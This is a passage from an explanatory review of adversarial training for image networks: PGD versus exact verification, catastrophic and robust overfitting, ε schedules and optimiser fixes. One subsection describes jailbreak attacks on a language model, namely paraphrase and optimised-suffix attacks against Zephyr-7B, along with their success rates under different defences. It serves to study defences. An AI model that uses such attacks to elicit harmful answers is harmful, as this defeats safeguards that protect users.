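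They trained a small MNIST network, with fewer than 100 hidden units, once in the ordinary way and once with Mądry and colleagues' method. For each of ten test digits, they searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits. The search finished in 38 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network and 81 for the adversarially trained one. In the 35 cases that finished for both, adversarial training increased the average smallest perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of those cases, however, it reduced the smallest perturbation, by an average of 12.8%.

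This is much better evidence than surviving an attack. For these digits, adversarial training moved most adversarial examples farther away, so gradient masking can't explain the improvement.

The exact distances also show how close gradient attacks come to the true minimum. Carlini and colleagues compared them with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest successful perturbation. On the adversarially trained network, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.211 in the 81 finished cases, while the true minimum averaged 0.193. The exact method improved on the attack by an average of about 12% on both networks, so adversarial training had not made the attack noticeably less reliable.

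Carlini and colleagues read this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about first-order attacks, and on average it is. But for one image of a 9, the nearest adversarial example was 21% to 47% closer than the one the attack found, depending on the target digit. In the worst cases they examined, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Gradient descent could find that example after a small step toward it. Random steps didn't help much, so more random restarts would probably not have fixed these failures.

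Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD misses adversarial examples at a fixed ε on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. Their verifier uses mixed-integer programming, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that could switch on or off. The table includes networks trained against PGD and networks trained on an upper bound on the robust loss. The last column gives the share of vulnerable digits for which PGD found no adversarial example, among digits that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

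| Training and network | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | True error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| PGD, convolutional | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| Upper bound, convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Upper bound, convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Upper bound, convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
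| Upper bound, convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

For the fully connected network trained against PGD, the attack understated the true error by only 0.71 points. Even so, PGD missed 71 digits, about one in eight of those an attacker could flip. The network had also been trained with ε = 0.15, so this test at ε = 0.1 was easier than its training.

For the convolutional network trained against PGD, the verifier ran out of time on 3% of the digits, so the attack might have missed anywhere from a few of the vulnerable digits to half of them.

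PGD missed more of the vulnerable digits at larger ε, but only on the networks trained on an upper bound. Each of these networks was trained for its own ε, so the size of the box isn't the only difference between them. Still, PGD missed about a fifth of the vulnerable digits on one of them at ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST benchmark value.

Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD with one random start almost always succeeded when an image had an adversarial example nearby, but failed much more often when the nearest one was almost ε away. In that case, PGD can probably reach it from only a small part of the box. They point out that a network could therefore look robust under PGD if its adversarial examples lay just inside the edge of the box. PGD training might produce such a network, because it penalises only the examples that the attack finds. These misses are fairly mild, though, because the network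 does resist slightly smaller perturbations of the same images.

### How far the small cases reach

The number of units that can switch limits exact verification more than the total number of units does. In the fully connected network trained against PGD, only about 55 of the 400 ReLUs could switch inside a typical box, and the verifier needed 3.7 seconds per digit. The convolutional network trained against PGD had about 546 such units and took 136 seconds. The same convolutional architecture trained on an upper bound had 121 and took 3.5 seconds.

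Tjeng and colleagues also verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at ε = 8/255. PGD found an error of 76.5%, and the true error was between 77.3% and 77.6%. But this network was trained to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which kept almost all its units from switching between active and inactive, and it misclassified 72.9% of clean images. The result is therefore weak evidence about Mądry and colleagues' wide network, which was far more accurate on clean images.

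It isn't obvious whether PGD would miss more or less on a network like that. The CIFAR-10 box is about a tenth as wide as the usual MNIST box, which should make the loss closer to linear and PGD more accurate. But the network is much deeper and has four times as many inputs, which could create more places for the attack to get stuck.

Verifying a finished network also doesn't show what PGD missed earlier in training, when the weights were different. Using the verifier as the attack during training would show this, but at 3.7 seconds per digit, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 60 hours.

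## Training runs that vary the strength of the attack

Researchers can train full-size image networks against attacks of different strengths, keep the rest of the training the same, and compare the networks' robustness. If perturbations that the attack misses are a major cause of poor robustness, training with a stronger attack should produce a more robust network. Strengthening the attack has the largest effect when the original attack takes only one gradient step.

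### A second way to reach a low training loss

Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks had zero accuracy under PGD, which they put down to overfitting. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more specific explanation. One-step training replaces the robust loss with the loss at the single perturbation δ₁(θ) that the attack returns:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ₁(θ), y) ]

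The perturbation depends on θ, so a flexible enough network can bring this loss close to zero in two ways. It can become robust, or its gradient at the clean image can point in a harmless direction, so that the attack returns a weak perturbation even though much stronger ones exist elsewhere in the box. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate global minimum. Both outcomes are global minima of the training loss, so a better optimiser would not necessarily find the robust one.

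They found signs of the degenerate minimum in a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ε = 16/256. The training attack took one step toward the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. This attack reached 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, but they had not vanished, since their average norm was larger than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10).

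A small random step before the gradient step exposed this, raising the network's error from 26.6% to 64.8% while keeping the total perturbation within ε. Two gradient steps without the random step gave an error of 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried perturbations made using the adversarially trained network on an ordinary network of the same design. That network got 36.4% of the images wrong, compared with 43.8% when the perturbations came from another ordinary network. Adversarial training had made the attack itself weaker. If it had only taught the trained network to resist strong perturbations, those perturbations should still have worked well on other networks.

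The proposed fix, ensemble adversarial training, computes some perturbations on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken them. The highest error from any transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. But iterative attacks on the network's own gradients, and one-step attacks with a random start, still succeeded about as often as before. Ensemble training therefore helps mainly against attackers who don't have the network's weights.

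### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works for a while and then fails suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). Accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under the training attack stays high. Unlike robust overfitting, where robustness declines only on new images, the collapse also affects the training images.

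Wong and colleagues found that a random start can prevent the collapse. Their version of FGSM begins at a random point in the box, takes one step of size α, and clips the result back to the box. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, measured with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
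| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 min |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, one-step training using FGSM with a random start took much less compute than PGD training but was somewhat less effective. Their best FGSM run scored 4.6 points lower than their own PGD run, which used the same techniques for speeding up training. They conclude that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training, which is true if the comparison is with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published, for a different network and under a weaker attack.

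Single-step training can still produce real robustness. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained two small networks at ε = 0.3 and checked them with exact verification at ε = 0.1. The verified accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% after 40-step PGD training.

### Why one step stops working

One step is enough if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the box, as it does for a linear classifier. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) therefore tracked how linear the loss stays during training. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the gradients at the clean image and at a random point in the box. It is 1 if the two always point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

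In one run, a CIFAR-10 network was trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255. At first, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was nearly as effective as PGD's many steps. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

A simple example shows how a network can resist FGSM and still be easy to fool. Let t run from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the FGSM perturbation, and suppose the margin along this line is

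m(t) = 1 − 4t + 8·ReLU(t − 0.5)

The margin is 1 at the clean image, falls to −1 at t = 0.5, where the classifier is wrong, and climbs back to 1 at t = 1. FGSM jumps over the dip to t = 1, where the margin is as large as at the clean image. The training loss there is low, so training doesn't remove the dip, but an attack with smaller steps finds it easily. Wong and colleagues saw something similar in their collapsed networks, where PGD's perturbations tended to lie further inside the box than in robust networks.

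Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so the collapse doesn't require depth or a huge number of parameters. One filter became a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies noise. On a clean image, most of this filter's outputs were negative, so the ReLUs after it were off. Slight random noise switched nearly half of them on, which completely changed the gradient's direction. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

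In deep networks, they could not identify particular filters that caused the failure. They did show that training starts well because a one-layer network with random weights and enough filters has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5. FGSM is an effective attack at the start but becomes less effective as the weights change.

### What the repairs have in common

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it exposes the network to a wider variety of perturbations, inside the box as well as at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety wasn't the reason a random start helps.

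They point out that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. The clipping removes part of many steps, and other pixels end up short of the edge. The root-mean-square change per pixel is

ε·√(1/3 + r²/2 − r³/6), where r = α/ε

For α = 10/255 and ε = 8/255, r is 1.25 and the formula gives 0.89ε, or about 7/255. For α = 16/255, the setting at which Wong and colleagues' network collapsed despite its random start, r is 2 and the formula gives the full ε, the same as plain FGSM.

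If only the perturbation's length matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work equally well. With early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% with the full step. The single gradient is more reliable over the shorter distance, but training then ignores the outer part of the box of allowed perturbations.

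The random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it stopped working on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, training with the random start collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, although they did not repeat these compute-heavy runs with other random seeds.

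Another repair, described in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), is to train with plain FGSM and switch to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins. The network lost and regained its robustness several times and ended up robust. This is good evidence that the weak attack causes the collapse. If the parameters had fallen into a bad local minimum of the robust loss, a few batches with a stronger attack probably wouldn't have got them out.

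Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at the clean image and at a random point in the box differ in direction. It makes FGSM training about three times slower. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, averaged over five runs and measured with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
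|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| 2-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| 2-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The number of gradient steps an attack needs during training depends on ε. At ε = 8/255, the second step matters more than the next eight, which together add only 1.6 points. At ε = 16/255, two steps are not enough. The two-step result had a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others didn't. GradAlign prevented the collapse and improved the result a lot, but it made no improvement at ε = 8/255, where two-step training was already stable.

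### The collapse in slow motion

Researchers are still proposing explanations and fixes. *SORA* (2026) groups the fixes by strategy, including added randomness, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in its input.

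*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, and replaces FGSM's sign step with one that depends on an ℓp norm. Training with this step, a random start and an extra loss term reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and took 1.42 times as long as FGSM training. The same recipe with the ordinary FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs, so the new step seems to help, but three runs are too few to be sure.

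*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Finer measurements showed this cosine declining for 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, a warning that testing only once per epoch would miss.

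A weak test can miss the collapse. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was breaking the network. The early-stopping method of Wong and colleagues may have the same problem, because it uses five steps of PGD on one batch to detect a collapse.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged model stayed at 44–46% accuracy under 10-step PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but after the collapse it removed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that training does almost nothing to pull the weights back.

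The flat loss is less striking because Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which moves some of the target probability to the wrong classes. Under the usual definition of smoothing, the loss with ten classes cannot fall below about 1.44, while a uniform guess has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% at a loss of 1.9 would be about a sixth of the range between those two values. Pan also suggests that random noise makes the weights drift, but concedes that the drift has a persistent bias in plain FGSM training, where the measurements were made.

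Pan's repair resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. The resets don't fix plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts too. Pan therefore uses a one-step method with extra loss terms that push the network to give similar outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none of four did with them. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

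These four runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Multi-step PGD training scored 50.49% with weight averaging and 44.33% without it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Pan's one-step method scored 27.15%, and multi-step training with weight averaging scored 26.90%. The extra loss terms make this an imperfect comparison of attacks. Still, a one-step attack that avoids collapse can train a network about as well as a multi-step one at this ε, and weight averaging made a bigger difference than the extra attack steps.

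### Step size, step count and timing

Wang and colleagues varied attacks that were already fairly strong. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, using step sizes from ε down to ε/8. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the best robustness against all the attacks they compared. They then fixed the step size at ε/6 and varied the number of steps from 10 to 40, which hardly changed the results.

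An attack with steps of ε/6 needs at most 12 steps to cross the box if the gradient keeps its signs, so it's not surprising that further steps added little. But the ability to cross the box doesn't fully explain the effect of step size. Twenty steps of ε/8 can also cross it, as can two steps of ε, yet training with either step size produced less robust networks. Large steps may overshoot a maximum, and small ones may leave too few steps to correct a poor start.

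In the step-size experiment, the more robust networks had more perturbations with a FOSC near zero, meaning that the attack could make little further first-order progress. The loss distributions were almost identical, so Wang and colleagues consider FOSC the better predictor of robustness. However, this is a correlation across a handful of settings, and both the networks and the attacks differed between settings.

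*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) gives a geometric reason why extra steps add so little. Each step of its attack moves part of the way toward the corner of the box of allowed perturbations that the gradient's signs point to, so the final perturbation is a weighted average of corners. If every step points to the same corner, the attack ends there, at the greatest possible Euclidean length. If two equally weighted steps disagree on 10% of the pixels, the perturbation is zero at those pixels and has about 95% of that length.

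Against robust networks, the perturbations from 20-step attacks came close to the maximum length. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts proved that when this happens, the later steps must stay near the earlier ones. This constraint is weak unless the length is very close to the maximum, because in the two-step example the final perturbation is still about 32% of the maximum length away from the first corner. The theorem also covers only the path that the attack takes.

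The length of the perturbations is also a warning sign of a collapse, and it takes little compute to measure. In an FGSM-trained network, the perturbations from a two-step attack became shorter as the collapse began, even though that attack fooled the network only 16% of the time. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use the length to adjust the attack during training, adding two steps when the perturbations are short and halving the number of steps when they are long.

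A stronger attack can even be worse early in training. When Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They suggest that very hard examples at the start interfere with learning useful features. The switch to PGD could also have let the network recover from any collapse.

The resulting training schedule allows a FOSC of 0.5 at the start and lowers the limit to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs. The attack on each image stops once it meets the current limit. On a small eight-layer network, the schedule raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.02% to 42.40% and clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17%. Under PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares class scores directly, accuracy rose only from 36.33% to 37.26%.

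The pattern was similar on the wide network that Mądry and colleagues had used. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 48.70% with the schedule and 45.8% without it, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack it was 47.27% and 46.8%. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, so the 0.47-point difference under Carlini–Wagner could easily be chance. The gain also mostly disappears when the attack's loss changes, which makes it weak evidence of greater robustness.

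The baseline figures come from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the schedule from that of other differences between the two training runs. Those other effects can be large. Wong and colleagues' table includes the same 45.8%, and their own PGD training beat it by 4.9 points on a different network. The small-network result is more convincing because Wang and colleagues trained both versions under the same scheme.

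These runs suggest that a bad inner solver can ruin training completely, but that improving a reasonably good one adds at most a few points. Missed perturbations are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors that remain after ordinary PGD training at ε = 8/255. The runs don't rule this out, because every attack they used follows gradients.

### When the training attack searches the wrong set

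In language models, a training attack can fail even if it solves its inner problem well. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Someone who wants a harmful answer has to choose tokens, and can't move from one token to another by a small gradient step. But the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which PGD can perturb within a small ℓ2 ball. This takes much less computation than searching over tokens. The perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens, so no user could type them.

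*MixAT* (2025) compares this kind of training with training on actual text. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded against Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, so lower is better. The last column shows the share for which at least one attack succeeded, including several attacks not shown in the table.

| Perturbations used in training | Paraphrase attack | Optimised-suffix attack | At least one attack |
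|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Embeddings only | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Optimised suffixes only | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Embeddings or paraphrases | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Embeddings around paraphrases (MixAT) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

The optimised-suffix attack appends tokens chosen by a gradient-guided search. Training on these suffixes stopped that attack completely but did much less against paraphrases, while training on paraphrases was weaker against suffixes. Embedding training did fairly well against both, but an attack that repeatedly refines its prompt still succeeded on 55% of the requests.

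More PGD steps probably wouldn't fix this. A paraphrase can use entirely different words, which may put its embeddings far outside the ball around the original request. Training on even the exact worst-case perturbation in that ball would then not protect against the paraphrase. MixAT paraphrases the request first and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so the ball is centered on the paraphrase.

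All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably had only 40 requests, and MixAT's 15% would be six of them. The improvement over embedding training is still large enough to be convincing, but the last two rows of the table differ by only three requests. The training also made the model less helpful. Its score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 98.8% to 74.0% with MixAT and to 50.0% with embedding training alone.

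## Training runs that examine the parameter updates

Once the training attack is reasonably good, strengthening it adds only a few points of robustness, so the parameter updates may cause more of the remaining errors. Several groups have kept PGD as the attack and studied how the robust loss changes with the parameters θ. They found that a larger ε makes this loss harder to minimize. But a network can also reach a low robust loss on its training images and still do badly on new ones, and some of the evidence does not separate this problem from the difficulty of minimizing the loss.

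### When the best model ignores its input

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) began *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* with linear classifiers. They proved that when ε exceeds some threshold, setting every weight to zero gives the lowest robust loss, so the classifier gives the same output for every image.

With two classes, the formula for the worst-case margin gives the threshold. Suppose the loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)) and the classifier has no constant term b. As the weights move away from zero in a direction w, the average worst-case margin changes at the rate

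w·m − ε‖w‖₁

where m is the average of y·x over the training examples. If ε is at least as large as every entry of m in absolute value, this rate is never positive, so no direction lowers the loss. The loss is convex, so zero weights are then optimal. Balcan and colleagues would call every feature non-robust in this case.

Liu and colleagues write that training "completely fails" here. It fails because no linear model does better at that ε. Gradient descent that ends at zero has found the global minimum, so a better optimiser wouldn't help.

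### How the worst perturbation jumps

For deep networks, Liu and colleagues blame abrupt changes in the worst perturbation. Their illustration has one input, x = 1, one parameter θ, and the loss log(1 + exp(θ(x + δ))). If θ is positive, the attacker does best with δ = ε. If θ is negative, the best choice is δ = −ε. As θ rises through zero, the worst perturbation therefore jumps from −ε to ε, however small the change in θ. The robust loss is

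φ(θ) = log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|))

and its slope is (1 − ε)/2 just below zero and (1 + ε)/2 just above.

With ε = 0.6, the slope is 0.2 for negative θ and 0.8 for positive θ. Both are positive, so gradient descent passes through zero and continues more slowly toward negative θ. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, but gradient descent keeps overshooting it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step from just above zero lands at about −0.11, and θ takes about eleven small steps to get back before the next overshoot. The gradient's magnitude never falls below about 0.1, although the loss stays within about 0.011 of its minimum. Large gradients at the end of training therefore don't necessarily mean that the solution is bad.

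For networks with smooth activation functions, Liu and colleagues proved that

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

where A and B limit how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. The second term stays the same however close θ₁ and θ₂ are, which leaves room for a jump. They also proved that late in a long run, the gradient norm exceeds γεB with probability less than 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for γ of at least 2. At γ = 10 this is about 5%. They conclude that the gradients don't vanish. But both results are upper bounds, so they can't show that jumps or large gradients actually occur.

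The experiments provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with ε between 0 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 batches, networks with a larger ε had smaller gradients, moved less from their starting weights, and reduced their training error more slowly. During the last 2,000 batches, the gradients instead almost vanished at ε = 0 and were larger at larger ε, as in the one-parameter example.

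An early stall can become permanent if every ReLU in a layer outputs zero for all the training images. The network's output is then constant, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens in narrow networks at large ε. This may be why Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks predicted one class for every input. Small networks don't always fail for lack of capacity, because researchers have made small robust networks by pruning large ones.

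Liu and colleagues also found sharper minima at larger ε. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which give the curvature of the loss in the directions where it curves most. To connect this curvature to the jumps, they shifted the final weights by equal amounts in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found. The two perturbations were very similar when the shifts were along a random direction, but much less alike along the direction of greatest curvature, where robust error also rose sharply. This fits the explanation, but a shift that damages the network so much would probably change the perturbations anyway.

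### Raising ε gradually

Starting with a small ε is one remedy when a large ε stalls training at the start. Liu and colleagues increased ε from zero to its target along either a straight line or a cosine curve. On MNIST, this made training work over a wider range of learning rates. On CIFAR-10, they also tried restarting the ε and learning-rate schedules twice and combining the three resulting networks into an ensemble. The table gives the highest robust error that any of their five attacks found, so lower is better. VGG is an older convolutional design.

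| Network | Constant ε | Cosine increase | Linear increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 19.58% | 16.78% | 17.05% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 58.65% | 58.88% | 58.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 57.26% | 56.16% | 55.69% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, ensemble | 56.56% | 55.80% | 55.63% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ensemble | 50.98% | 50.54% | 50.68% |

On CIFAR-10, raising ε gradually reduced the error by at most 1.6 points, and in one case increased it slightly. The restarts and the ensemble improved ResNet-18 by 6.3 points even with a constant ε. An early stall therefore seems to explain little of the error at ε = 8/255 when training starts from random weights.

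Raising ε gradually can matter far more in fine-tuning. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained six networks, all pretrained without adversarial examples, on five small image datasets. With ε fixed at 4/255, training on photographs of car models made almost no progress until about epoch 25 of 50. Their schedule keeps ε at zero for 12 epochs, raises it steadily until epoch 37, and then holds it at the target. In the most extreme case, on the car dataset, the schedule increased a network's robust accuracy from 1.6% to 74.1% and its clean accuracy from 2.8% to 90.9%.

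Both runs used the same network, data, attack and final ε, so this is good evidence that badly timed parameter updates can ruin training. The increase in ε also has to be gradual. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from zero to the full ε, accuracy collapsed and recovered only if the switch came early.

The schedule doesn't always help, though. At 4/255, a fixed ε gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule did in 9 of the 30 combinations of network and dataset. When the pretrained network was already robust, the schedule usually reduced robust accuracy at that ε. The schedule helps by avoiding a stall, so it has much less benefit when the starting weights don't cause one.

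### Corners and kinks

Liu and colleagues' bound doesn't establish that the robust loss has kinks. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) points out that the bound ignores how the worst perturbation depends on θ. If that perturbation changes gradually with θ, the robust loss can still be smooth. Whether it is smooth depends partly on the shape of the perturbation set.

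When a linear classifier's weights change from (2, 0.01) to (2, −0.01), the worst perturbation of an input labelled +1 in the ℓ∞ box with ε = 0.1 jumps from one corner, (−0.1, −0.1), to another, (−0.1, 0.1). In an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, the worst perturbation points directly against the weights, so its second coordinate moves only from −0.0005 to 0.0005.

Kanai and colleagues proved that, for neural networks, a local maximiser inside the perturbation set or on the surface of an ℓ2 ball moves smoothly with θ if the loss around it is smooth and curved enough. Their proof doesn't extend to maximisers on the surface of an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ norm itself has kinks. The proof also covers only one maximiser at a time, and under either constraint the worst perturbation can still jump from one maximiser to a distant one. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*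 (2025) reports that the robust loss changes abruptly for attacks that alter a limited number of pixels, and that the changes get worse as that number grows.

The theory also suggests a conflict between the inner and outer problems. When the loss is flatter around a maximiser, a small change in θ can move that maximiser farther. Flattening the loss with respect to the input is a common way to improve robustness, but it could make the parameter updates harder.

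As a remedy, Kanai and colleagues used EntropySGD, an optimiser that minimises a kind of average of the loss over nearby parameters. They proved that this average is smooth even when the loss isn't. On CIFAR-10, EntropySGD increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2% for ResNet-18 and from 51.9% to 53.3% for a wide residual network.

Training was also faster, as the theory predicts. But the network was less accurate on attacked training images than one trained with ordinary gradient descent. If kinks had kept the optimiser from fitting the training images, smoothing out the kinks should have improved that accuracy. The gain in robustness therefore seems to come mostly from better performance on new images.

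### Larger and more variable gradients

A parameter step works best when the gradients of the images in its batch roughly agree. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, measured these gradients for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. As ε increased from 0 to 8/255, the average gradient norm rose from 4.25 to 10.04. The variance rose only from 118 to 122 as ε reached 4/255, then climbed to 185 at 8/255. After a cut in the learning rate, both the norm and the variance fell in ordinary training but rose in adversarial training.

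The ENGM optimiser caps the norm of each image's gradient before averaging, so that a few images can't dominate the step. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.77% to 49.24%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.70% to 83.44%. The exact method makes each parameter step about 8.5 times slower. A faster approximation reached 48.06% under AutoAttack, with steps that took 25% longer than usual.

ENGM also reduced the loss of robustness that occurs late in training. Accuracy under PGD ended 13.2% below its best value (in relative terms) with the usual optimiser, and at most 3.9% below with ENGM. Dabouei and colleagues infer that widely varying gradients are a major cause of the late loss of robustness.

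Less noise isn't always better, though. Sun, Sinha and Zhang (2023), in *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization*, found that robustness on new images improves with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and a higher ratio means noisier updates. ENGM may instead help because it gives less weight to images with very large gradients, which could be the ones a network can fit only by memorising them.

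### When the training loss falls and robustness gets worse

A drop in robust test accuracy late in training is called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD for 200 epochs. Its robust error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then rose to 51.4% by the end. The robust loss on the training images kept falling, and the error on clean test images improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

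The final network is less robust than the network from around epoch 100 but has a lower robust training loss, so the drop in robustness can't be a failure to reduce the training objective. A better optimiser would only have reached that low loss sooner. The minimax problem concerns the average robust loss over all possible data, but training can lower only the average over the training images.

A weak attack is also an unlikely cause. Rice and colleagues point out that robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, can't be detected on the training images. PGD might have missed a rise in the true training loss, but a network that masked its gradients would probably look more robust on test images too, and this network looked less robust.

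The effect appeared on every dataset they tried. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain, because the error varied a lot over the last five epochs. A larger ε makes the overfitting worse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the overfitting is much milder on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 than at the usual 8/255.

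Early stopping recovers nearly all of the robustness lost to overfitting. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of a ResNet-18 that was most robust on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version at any point in training. Penalties on large weights and two kinds of image augmentation did worse when training ran to the end, with errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Wider networks were more robust, but they overfitted too.

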